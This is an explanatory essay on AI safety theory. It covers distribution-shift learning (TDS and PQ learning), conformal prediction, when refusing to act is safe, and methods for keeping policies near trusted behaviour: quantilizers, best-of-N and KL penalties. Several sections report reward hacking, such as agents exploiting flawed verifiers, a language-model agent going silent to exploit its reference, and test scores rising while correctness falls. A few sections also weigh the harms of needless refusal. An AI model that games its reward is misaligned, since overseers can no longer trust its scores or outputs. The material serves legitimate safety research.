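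Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the world model is the weakest part of the proposal. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps design a pathogen, the model would have to include human biology in enormous detail. Even if the model's physical laws were perfect, nobody could measure the initial conditions precisely enough. A proof about a machine also stops applying if someone alters the machine, so users would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

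One reply is that a model need not be exact if it is conservative enough. The interval proof for the bridge needs only an upper limit on the slip probability, not its true value. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include explicit uncertainty. Supporters also point out that engineers rely on imperfect models with safety margins when they build bridges and aircraft. They add that many useful tasks need only a model of a limited domain. Power grids are a good example because their physics is well understood, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 power-grid cases in the 2026 competition.

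This reply is convincing for the bridge and the power grid but much less so for biology or human conversation. A cautious model has to be wide enough to include the real world and narrow enough to permit useful actions. If the engineers could say only that the slip probability is below 5%, they could not prove that crossing beats the detour. A model of human conversation wide enough to trust would probably include some disastrous reaction to almost any sentence, so no useful chatbot could pass verification.

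Another argument for the proposal is that AI systems could do most of the work. The 2026 competition offers some support. Developers built the runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. But a verifier is the easiest component to test, because other tools can attempt the same cases and anyone can check a counterexample. People could check a world model written by an AI system only by comparing it with reality, which is the step Dickson doubts.

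Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to build shared tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy networks. Engineers already have good equations for these areas, so success there would show that the method is useful but would not answer Dickson's objection about biology.

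## Can a system tell when its guarantee no longer applies?

A system cannot tell from its certificate alone whether the premise, such as a slip probability of at most 2.08% on every plank, still holds. But once deployed, it does observe the situations it meets, even if it isn't given the right answers. Learning theorists have studied when a program can use such unlabelled data either to prove that its predictions are still accurate or to withhold them.

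The obvious method is to compare the deployment inputs with the training inputs and raise an alarm if their distributions differ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that even simple versions of this comparison can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements per input. The comparison would also raise many false alarms, because many shifts don't reduce a predictor's accuracy.

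### Rejecting the whole batch

Suppose a robot has to classify planks as slippery or safe from their temperature. Planks are slippery only between two unknown temperature limits, because ice is slickest near its melting point and warm planks have no ice. In 1,000 labelled training readings, the slippery planks range from −4 °C to 1 °C, and the nearest safe readings are −6 °C and 2 °C. The lower limit must then lie between −6 and −4 °C and the upper limit between 1 and 2 °C. Every interval that fits the training data gives the same answers outside these two gaps, so the robot can only be wrong inside them.

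If 2% of the readings in a new town fall into the gaps, the robot is wrong about at most 2% of the planks there, no matter how else the weather differs. If 30% do, it could be wrong about as many as 30%.

Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, generalises this check. The true rule f belongs to a known class, such as all intervals. The learner receives training inputs with their labels f(x) and deployment inputs without labels. It either rejects the deployment data or accepts and returns a predictor h. For a chosen error limit ε and failure probability δ, it must meet two conditions:

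- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, it either rejects or returns an h that is wrong on at most a share ε of the deployment distribution.
- Completeness: if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 5%, the robot accepts the first town and rejects the second, even though it would have classified at least 70% of the planks there correctly. Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects. The robot satisfies completeness because, with 1,000 training readings, a fresh reading from the same distribution falls into the gaps at most 0.4% of the time on average. But the definition still allows a learner to reject after any shift, however small.

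### Refusing single inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) had earlier defined a finer model called PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. A PQ learner returns a predictor and a selector, which decides whether to answer or refuse each input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of Q it answers wrongly plus the share of P it refuses must be at most ε. In the second town, the robot would refuse the 30% of planks in the gaps and classify the rest.

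The definition limits refusals on inputs from the training distribution P because a learner may have good reason to refuse most inputs from a very different deployment distribution Q. As with failure rates in trial runs, the share of Q that the learner refuses is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q. The error limit counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs, not just the ones answered. With ε = 5%, a learner that refuses 90% of its inputs could be wrong on half of those it answers.

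A learner has to judge its deployment inputs together, not just one at a time. Suppose none of the 1,000 training planks was slippery. Any slippery interval must then lie between two neighbouring training readings, but it could be between any two. If 200 deployment readings fall in one such gap, calling all those planks safe could cause 200 errors, even though each reading would look ordinary on its own. The learner can instead refuse to classify planks in any gap that holds more than, say, ten deployment readings, and call the rest safe. It then makes at most ten errors, because the interval can lie in only one gap.

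Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to other classes with an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a predictor h, then searches for another rule that fits the training labels but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs. It refuses the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains. At that point, h can give wrong answers on at most a share ε of the inputs, because otherwise the true rule would meet the search condition and the search would continue.

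The general guarantee needs a lot of data. For intervals, with 10,000 training readings, 10,000 deployment readings and δ = 5%, it guarantees only an error rate of at most 26% and a refusal rate on training inputs of at most 13%. With a million of each, the limits fall to about 3% and 1.5%. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) turns the idea into a practical alarm by training classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on new data. Unusually strong disagreement indicates a harmful shift but does not bound the error.

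A simpler approach is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, but this can fail. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example in which the true rule divides the plane by a line through the centre, the training points lie to the north and south, and deployment adds points to the east and west. The learner must refuse the new points because the old ones do not determine their labels. But no line through the centre has both old points on one side and both new points on the other, since north and south are directly opposite each other. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm first splits the points by their predicted label. Each half then contains one old and one new point, which a line can separate.

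### Which rules a program can learn

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a labelled dataset. This is NP-hard even for some simple classes of rules, including halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Klivans and colleagues found faster TDS algorithms by assuming that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, without restricting the deployment inputs.

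One method compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. It rejects the deployment data if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much from its value in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The method works if the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on average in training. Matching moments keep them close in deployment, because their squared difference is also a polynomial, and moments determine the average of any polynomial. At degree four, the method compares about 1,000 moments for ten inputs and 42 billion for 1,000 inputs.

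The table gives running times for d inputs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. A log-concave distribution, such as a bell curve, has a density whose logarithm is concave.

| Rule to learn | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the origin | Log-concave, standardised | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian | d^(log 1/ε) |
| Decision tree of size s | Uniform over yes/no inputs | d^(log s/ε) |
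| Intersection of k halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform over yes/no inputs | d^(k⁶/ε²) |
| Any convex region | Gaussian | At least 2^d |

Ordinary learning of convex regions, without a shift, takes about 2^√d steps. For d = 100 inputs, that is roughly a thousand steps, compared with 10³⁰ for TDS learning, again ignoring constants.

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended TDS learning to neural networks that predict numbers. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which respond smoothly to their inputs, if the training inputs are bounded and meet a condition on their moments. For more general units, the running time can be exponential. With ten units in one hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the bound on running time is about 2⁶³². The algorithm fits its own predictor, essentially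 a polynomial, so it does not certify an already trained network.

### Why the two models are equivalent

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that a program can turn any TDS learner that works for every training distribution into a PQ learner, with only a polynomial increase in running time. This holds even though PQ learning, which must identify which inputs are the problem, appears much more demanding. The converse was already known, since a program can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole batch whenever the PQ learner refuses too much of it.

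Suppose a TDS learner nearly always accepts a batch of m training inputs but often rejects a batch of m deployment inputs. If we replace the training inputs with deployment inputs one at a time, at least one replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 1/m of the total drop. At that step, the learner acts as a weak test of whether a single input came from training or deployment.

The program combines many weak tests into a strong one by sending inputs down a branching series of tests and running the TDS learner again on the inputs that reach each branch. If hardly any training inputs reach a branch, the program refuses every input there. If hardly any deployment inputs reach it, the program can give any answer. If the learner accepts the inputs in a branch, the program uses the predictor it returns. In the town where 30% of readings fall into the gaps, this process would gradually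 isolate the gaps.

The equivalence means that hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning when nothing is assumed about the training inputs. Kalai and Kanade had shown that fast PQ learning of conjunctions, such as "wet and cold and shaded", would also provide a fast way to learn DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), the best known algorithm for learning DNF formulas takes time 2^O(n^(1/3)) for n inputs. For halfspaces, TDS learning to accuracy ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, 2026) gave the first algorithm that learns an intersection of even two halfspaces in less than exponential time. Fast TDS algorithms would therefore solve problems that had resisted decades of work, but these results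 do not prove that such algorithms are impossible.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also show that halfspaces become easy if the learner can ask a labeller about inputs of its own choosing before it sees the deployment data. It asks about random points and uses their labels to work out the direction of the boundary. The learner then answers inputs that lie clearly on one side and refuses those too close to the boundary. If too few training inputs are far enough from the boundary, it first rescales them and then repeats the procedure on those it could not yet answer. On the bridge, engineers could cool a plank to −5 °C and test it, which would halve the lower gap. Ten such tests would shrink it from two degrees to two thousandths of a degree. Such queries help only if somebody can produce and label the inputs.

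### When no rule is perfect

The discussion so far has assumed that one rule fits all the labels exactly. Real labels contain errors, and the best rule may differ between training and deployment. Let λ be the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves. Earlier TDS guarantees limited the deployment error to λ, plus the lowest achievable training error, plus ε. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs and the training and deployment distributions are the same, λ is 10%, so the guarantee only limits deployment error to 15% + ε.

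*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) reduces this to λ + ε, or 10% + ε in the example. The new benchmark requires that, for every rule in the class, the share of deployment inputs on which the predictor disagrees with that rule be at most the rule's training error plus ε. The predictor's deployment error is at most λ + ε because it cannot exceed the predictor's disagreement with the rule that achieves λ plus that rule's own deployment error. If nothing has shifted, a further procedure can turn an efficient learner of this kind into one with error close to the best possible 5%. However, for halfspaces with Gaussian training data, a broad family of algorithms needs time of at least d^Ω(1/ε) to meet the stronger benchmark.

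Label errors do more harm in PQ learning, where their effect grows as the limit on refusals gets lower. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest known bound. If the best rule has a training error of 0.1% and no deployment error, the bound on wrong answers is 4% + ε when the learner may refuse 5% of training inputs, but 20% + ε when it may refuse only 1%. The paper also gives a tolerant form of TDS learning, which must accept when the shift is small in total variation.

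None of these methods can measure λ, because that would require deployment labels. Suppose a new varnish makes planks slippery at 5 °C. The distribution of temperatures hasn't changed, so the completeness condition requires the learner to accept, even though its predictions may be badly wrong. Moss that raises the slip rate without affecting any sensor would also escape detection. A system has to observe outcomes to notice such changes.

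### A range for each prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a range of plausible answers to each prediction. Suppose a robot predicts how long a crossing will take, and engineers record its errors on 99 calibration trips. If the 95th smallest error is 8 seconds, the next prediction plus or minus 8 seconds contains the true time with probability at least 95%. This holds if all 100 trips come from the same distribution, because the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A robot with 60 seconds of battery could refuse to cross unless the whole range is below 60 seconds.

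This argument fails when the distribution shifts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this with two groups of inputs, one of which has larger errors. Suppose errors never exceed 5 seconds on dry days and are spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds on wet days. If 20% of a large set of calibration trips are on wet days, the 95% range extends 15 seconds either side of the prediction. In a town where half the trips are on wet days, this range contains the true time for only 87.5% of trips.

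*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration trip by its density ratio, which is how likely the trip is in deployment relative to calibration. Here a wet trip has a weight of 2.5 and a dry one 0.625, and the range widens to 18 seconds, which restores 95% coverage. The new trip is also weighted. With 99 calibration trips, if the new trip's weight is more than about five, its range becomes unlimited, which is equivalent to giving no prediction.

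*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only if the density ratios are known. Every situation that occurs in deployment must also have had some chance of appearing in calibration, and the true answer must depend on the input in the same way as before. Even then, the 95% is an average over all trips and all calibration samples the engineers might have drawn. In the example, the range covers every dry trip but only 90% of wet ones. The 95% also doesn't apply separately to the trips the robot chooses to make. If it crosses only a tenth of the time, half of those crossings could take longer than predicted and the 95% would still hold. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the calibration sample actually drawn. In its example, one group is 21 times as likely in deployment as in calibration, and 2,100 calibration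 examples count as only 100 under bounds based on the largest ratio.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no density ratios but must see the outcome of each prediction. It widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. With a target of 5% misses and a typical step size of 0.01, the actual share of misses over 10,000 trips is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target, however the environment changes. Over 1,000 trips, it is guaranteed only to be within ten points. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so all the misses could fall in the same wet month. A robot that refuses to cross also never finds out how long the crossing would have taken, so it gets no feedback for correcting its ranges.

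### From predictions to actions

These results concern predictions, but an agent's value depends on what happens over a whole run. They would apply most directly when the predictor is itself the policy, as in imitation learning. DAgger's bound depends on how often the policy errs in the situations it visits, and a TDS learner could certify such an error rate from a recording of those situations. But if the TDS learner returns a new predictor, the agent behaves differently and visits situations the recording does not cover.

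*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) studies a related problem, feedback covariate shift, in which the next inputs depend on the data already collected. Weighted conformal prediction can remain valid if the weights account for this dependence. For a robot on a bridge, engineers would know the policy's action probabilities, but they would also need to know how the planks respond, which is usually the uncertain part of the model.

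A system may also have to act before it can collect the batch of observations it needs to check whether its guarantee still applies. A robot could record plank temperatures for a week before its first crossing, but a car that meets a confusing road closure has to act long before it has seen a thousand similar ones.

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a method that avoids both problems. The learner answers only where all the rules in its class that fit the training data agree. If the true rule is in the class and the training labels are correct, every answer is right, wherever the input came from, even if the agent's own actions led to it. No learner with this guarantee can answer more inputs. However, the method may answer almost nothing. When none of the training planks was slippery, it would refuse every temperature it had not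 already seen, whereas the PQ learner could answer most of them. With a class as flexible as large neural networks, it would refuse almost every new input, because some networks that fit the training data would give different answers.

### Is refusing to act safe?

When a classifier refuses an input, someone else can make the decision, but an agent that refuses to act is still choosing an action, because standing still has consequences. Stopping is nearly harmless for a car in an empty car park, but can be dangerous on a motorway. Suppose a car that stops in its lane there has a 1 in 200 chance of being hit, while driving on with an unreliable reading of the road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. Stopping would then be five times as dangerous. Whether the agent should refuse depends on the risks of both choices, and the methods above estimate at most one of them.

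The risk of refusing also depends on when the agent does it. Before the bridge, the robot can refuse at no risk by staying on the bank. If it loses confidence after two planks, and the probability of slipping is 3% on each plank, going back carries a 5.9% risk of a fall and going on carries 8.7%. To refuse safely, the agent must therefore still be able to reach a safe state, which engineers may be able to prove with an invariant set or a barrier function. The proof has to hold in the unusual conditions that trigger the refusal. A plan to pull over, for example, is of little use if it relies on the camera that has just failed.

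Because rare situations cluster, refusals do too. A power cut that knocks out every traffic light in a city could make a fleet of self-driving cars stop at once and block ambulances. Refusals can also affect the same people repeatedly. A delivery robot that refuses to cross icy bridges may never fall, but the people on the far side would get no deliveries all winter. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data under-represent some group, and recommend collecting more varied data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

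## Does staying close to trusted behaviour keep choices sound?

When an agent refuses to act, a careful person can often take over. Engineers could instead make the agent behave much like that person from the start. They would record careful people doing the task, train a policy to imitate them, and let the agent improve on this trusted policy only within a limited distance of it. Dejavu also kept new policies close to an old one, but mainly to reduce the data a test needed. Here, staying close is supposed to keep the agent safe.

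Engineers need to limit how far a policy departs from trusted behaviour because a reward function rarely covers everything they want. Suppose a delivery robot's reward counts parcels delivered and ignores damage. A strong optimiser will find whatever reckless shortcut earns the most reward, such as driving along a frozen river. Careful operators almost never do this, so a policy that stays close to their behaviour should rarely do it either.

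### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple version of this idea, called a quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected reward and draws at random from the best fraction q of them, measured by probability under that policy. An action can be a whole plan, such as a route. With q = 100% the agent imitates the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions the trusted policy might take.

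Let D(a) be the trusted policy's probability of action a, and c(a) the hidden cost of that action, which is never negative. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves, the quantilizer takes no action with a probability above D(a)/q. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ trusted policy's expected cost / q.

If the operators' expected cost is 0.001% of the maximum, a quantilizer with q = 1% has an expected cost of at most 0.1% of the maximum. If losing the robot is the only cost, the operators lose it on one trip in 100,000 and the quantilizer loses it on at most one in 1,000.

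The bound changes drastically when the trusted policy is an imperfect imitation. If the imitation differs from the operators by a total variation distance of e, its expected cost can be higher by e times the maximum cost, and the quantilizer divides this by q as well:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (trusted cost + e × maximum cost) / q.

With e = 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 10.1% of the maximum, and the actual loss can rise by about this much. Suppose the imitation takes a shortcut onto the ice on 0.1% of trips and loses the robot every time. If the shortcut earns the highest reward, it makes up a tenth of the top 1% of plans, so the quantilizer takes it on one trip in ten.

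Reducing the contribution of e to 0.1% again would require an imitation 100 times as accurate, which takes about 10,000 times as many demonstrations. Engineers could instead raise q to 50%, which lowers the bound to 0.2% but leaves the agent little better than an imitator. Because e is the error over a whole plan and imitation errors build up over a run, even an error of 0.1% per action can make the bound useless for q = 1% after 100 actions.

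Quantilizing each action separately is much riskier than quantilizing a whole plan. If the agent draws from the better half of actions at each of 20 steps, some sequences become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the trusted behaviour. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such repeated problems.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward overestimates how good an action is, by leaving out costs. If the reward can also leave out large benefits, a quantilizer may discard the actions that have them, and Carey proves that plain imitation then has the best guarantee. In Carey's three experiments, quantilizers had better true scores than agents that maximised the flawed reward. One reward measured how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. On that task, imitating only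 the best 1% of human demonstrations worked substantially better than imitating all of them. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

### Picking the best of several samples

Some robots already use best-of-N selection, a method closely related to quantilization. A policy proposes N actions, and the robot carries out the one that a scoring program, the verifier, rates highest. No action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under the policy alone, so the expected harm from one choice is at most N times the policy's own.

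*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules. The verifier used a simulator to predict the results of each proposed action. With an accurate verifier, raising N from 1 to 75 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 10.3% to 4.5%. With three deliberately flawed verifiers, the share fell only to 9.1% on average. In one group of tasks, violations rose from 10% to 18% as N went from 30 to 75. However, the researchers selected this group because it showed the problem, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

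Rejecting every action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe does not prevent the violations it misses. Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to recorded decisions in which the verifier misjudged the positions of objects. Unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161 when the number of proposed actions increased from five to 75, because a larger pool contains more actions that score well by mistake. Choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one of the flawed verifiers, but no single degree of randomness was best for all of them.

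### The price of an unlikely action

Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence instead. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fine-tuning from human feedback typically maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is often the model as it was before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward comes from a second model that predicts people's preferences, and the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting that model's errors.

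A quantilizer limits the density ratio of every action, but a KL penalty penalizes only the average logarithm of that ratio. If an action has a trusted probability of one in a million, taking it for certain gives a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Over an episode of 1,000 actions, this averages less than 0.014 nats per action. Taking the action on 1% of runs gives a total of only 0.08 nats, although the action is then 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A penalty can also be weaker than a fixed limit. With β = 0.1, taking the action for certain reduces the objective by 1.4, so the agent will take it whenever it adds more than 1.4 to the reward.

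A small KL divergence still guarantees a small total variation distance. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this to show that the probability of any bad outcome can change by at most √(KL/2). This limit is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats or more it is at least 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out.

An imperfect imitation weakens this guarantee too. Suppose the operators never drive onto the ice, but the imitator does so with a probability of one in a million. The divergence from the operators to the imitator, which standard training minimises, is a millionth of a nat. An agent that always drives onto the ice is 13.8 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the operators. So an agent can stay within its limit on divergence from the imitator while doing something that no operator would do.

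### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that better imitation may not solve this problem. It considers a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and weights each by its prior probability and its fit to the data. In an unfamiliar situation, many hypotheses that fit the data equally well predict different actions. A careful imitator must then give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, and an optimiser can seek out those actions.

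Their theorem uses an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are computer programs. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability. For any hypothesis about the operators and any event E that has never happened, such as hail on the bridge, another program can copy that hypothesis until E happens and maximise reward from then on. Both programs fit any amount of data collected before E equally well, so the copy is less probable only because it is longer. If it needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent that switches to it diverges from the imitator by about 13.9 nats.

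In general, the theorem guarantees that when a new event E happens, some policy has nearly the highest reward the agent could expect, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most a fixed multiple of

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, and d is a small constant. The last term depends on the product of v, the level of reward the policy must exceed, and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The bound does not depend on the length of the agent's life or on how safely the demonstrators behave. More demonstrations help only by using up the simple new events, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

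Total variation is an even worse limit in this setting. Even if the imitation is perfect, it lets the agent put all the probability it moves on reward-maximising actions, which the limit was meant to prevent.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but a real agent might never find it, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher talking with a student, and it earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation.

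With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few exchanges. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the divergence per word was smaller. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

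With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make a pattern certain even if the reference gives it a probability of only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited the error. However, the agent did not need an unprecedented event to exploit it, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that optimisers can exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but not the whole theorem.

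### An imitator that asks for help

They propose instead a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps the most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help. For example, suppose three hypotheses give an operator a 40%, 30% and 0% chance of crossing in hail, and a 60%, 70% and 100% chance of taking a detour. The imitator never crosses, takes the detour 60% of the time and asks for help the other 40%.

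If the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the demonstrator, and cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

However, the agent needs a person on call. In a toy example with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked for help on an average of 487 of 32,768 steps, though most steps required no decision. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests become rare. But the probability may fall only slightly faster than one over the cube root of time, which could leave it near 1% after a million steps. Nobody can yet compute this imitator for realistic problems, or even approximate it reliably. A KL limit around human behaviour may also keep a very capable agent from using much of its ability.

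### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL limit can fail even when the trusted policy is known exactly, because the reward may contain rare but very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward is heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

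The construction raises the probability of rewards above a high level t to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The table gives the resulting divergence from trusted behaviour, in nats, for a heavy tail, where the trusted probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Level t | New probability of exceeding t | Cost with the heavy tail | Cost with the light tail |
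|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the agent behaves as before 99.999% of the time. If the extreme rewards are errors, its measured reward rises by 10 or more, but its true performance hardly improves. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true performance, weakening the penalty improves true performance.

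Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, though they could search only a tiny share of possible texts. Capping the reward removes any heavy tail, and pass-or-fail rewards have none. But a cap can also cause errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

### The record in ordinary fine-tuning

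KL penalties have worked well in practice. Developers have used them to fine-tune many successful language models, in situations much like those the reference was trained on. The theorems describe the worst policy that a limit permits, and ordinary training may never get close to it. Tighter limits also helped in the teaching experiment. But Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain the success with language models, since real reward errors are probably not independent of true performance.

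The penalty also needs a good reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a tight penalty around a poor reference limits performance, while a loose one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured the first effect where training without a penalty already made wrong answers rarer. Adding a strong penalty restored the reference's mix of right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

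A trained model's distance from the original does not determine how good it is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied training that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. In theory, doing this k times has the same final effect as dividing β by k, so it should be no safer than a weaker penalty. In the experiments, it gave a significantly higher true reward than training in one stage, which suggests that how training reaches the final policy also matters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers instead of keeping the whole policy near the reference. This is cautious in the same way as the pessimistic imitator, but it works only if the method can detect unusual answers.

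Moya and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the reference and the reward can reliably separate right answers from wrong ones that earn the same reward. Suppose two programs pass every test but only one is correct. If the other were the correct one, the training record would be identical, so the penalty would push the model in the same direction and be wrong in one of the two cases. They propose having someone audit some of the accepted answers and using the results to steer training away from the errors. In an experiment with a language model, the test score rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the decline. Wrong answers are guaranteed to become rarer only if the audits cover every accepted error that the model might produce during training.

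## Why is behaviour far from the training distribution so hard to bound?

An auditor can check only the answers a model has given. Likewise, testing a policy on training situations doesn't bound its behaviour elsewhere, because two policies can agree in all of those situations and still differ completely in others.

### Policies that no test can separate

Suppose a robot has 20 sensors that each read yes or no, which makes about a million possible situations, and training covers all but 1,000 of them. If the robot chooses only between crossing and the detour, then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰¹, make the same choices throughout training. They include one that chooses correctly in all the remaining situations and one that chooses wrongly in all of them. A test that uses only training situations gives both the same score, however long it runs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David,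 2025) likewise argues that, for trained models in general, far more predictors fit a finite sample than predict as well as possible beyond it.

A better learning algorithm does not help by itself. If each untried situation has two possible answers and every pattern of right answers is equally likely, any policy is right in half of the situations on average, whatever it learned. This is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Learning works because real environments are more regular than this, but every bound on behaviour outside the training situations has to assume some such regularity.

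Smoothness is a common assumption. Suppose the slip probability changes by at most half a percentage point per degree, and engineers measured 2% at 5 °C. The slip probability is then at most 3% at 3 °C, where crossing is worth at least 0.859, and at most 7% at −5 °C, where crossing is worth at least 0.696. The bound weakens with distance from the data, and the assumption also becomes harder to trust. Water freezes at 0 °C, and no number of measurements above freezing would reveal a sudden jump in the slip probability there.

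### The domain adaptation bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known bound on error after a shift in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). The learner has labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, and picks a rule h from some class. Then

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ.

The learner can estimate the training error from its labelled data. The second term, d, measures how far the inputs have shifted. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. It never exceeds the total variation distance, is often much smaller, and can be estimated without labels. The last term, λ, is again the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule achieves.

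The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The share of inputs on which they disagree is at most d higher in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

With a training error of 1%, d = 4% and λ = 2%, the deployment error is at most 7%. Engineers can measure the training error and d, but measuring λ requires deployment labels, so they have to assume that one rule works well in both training and deployment.

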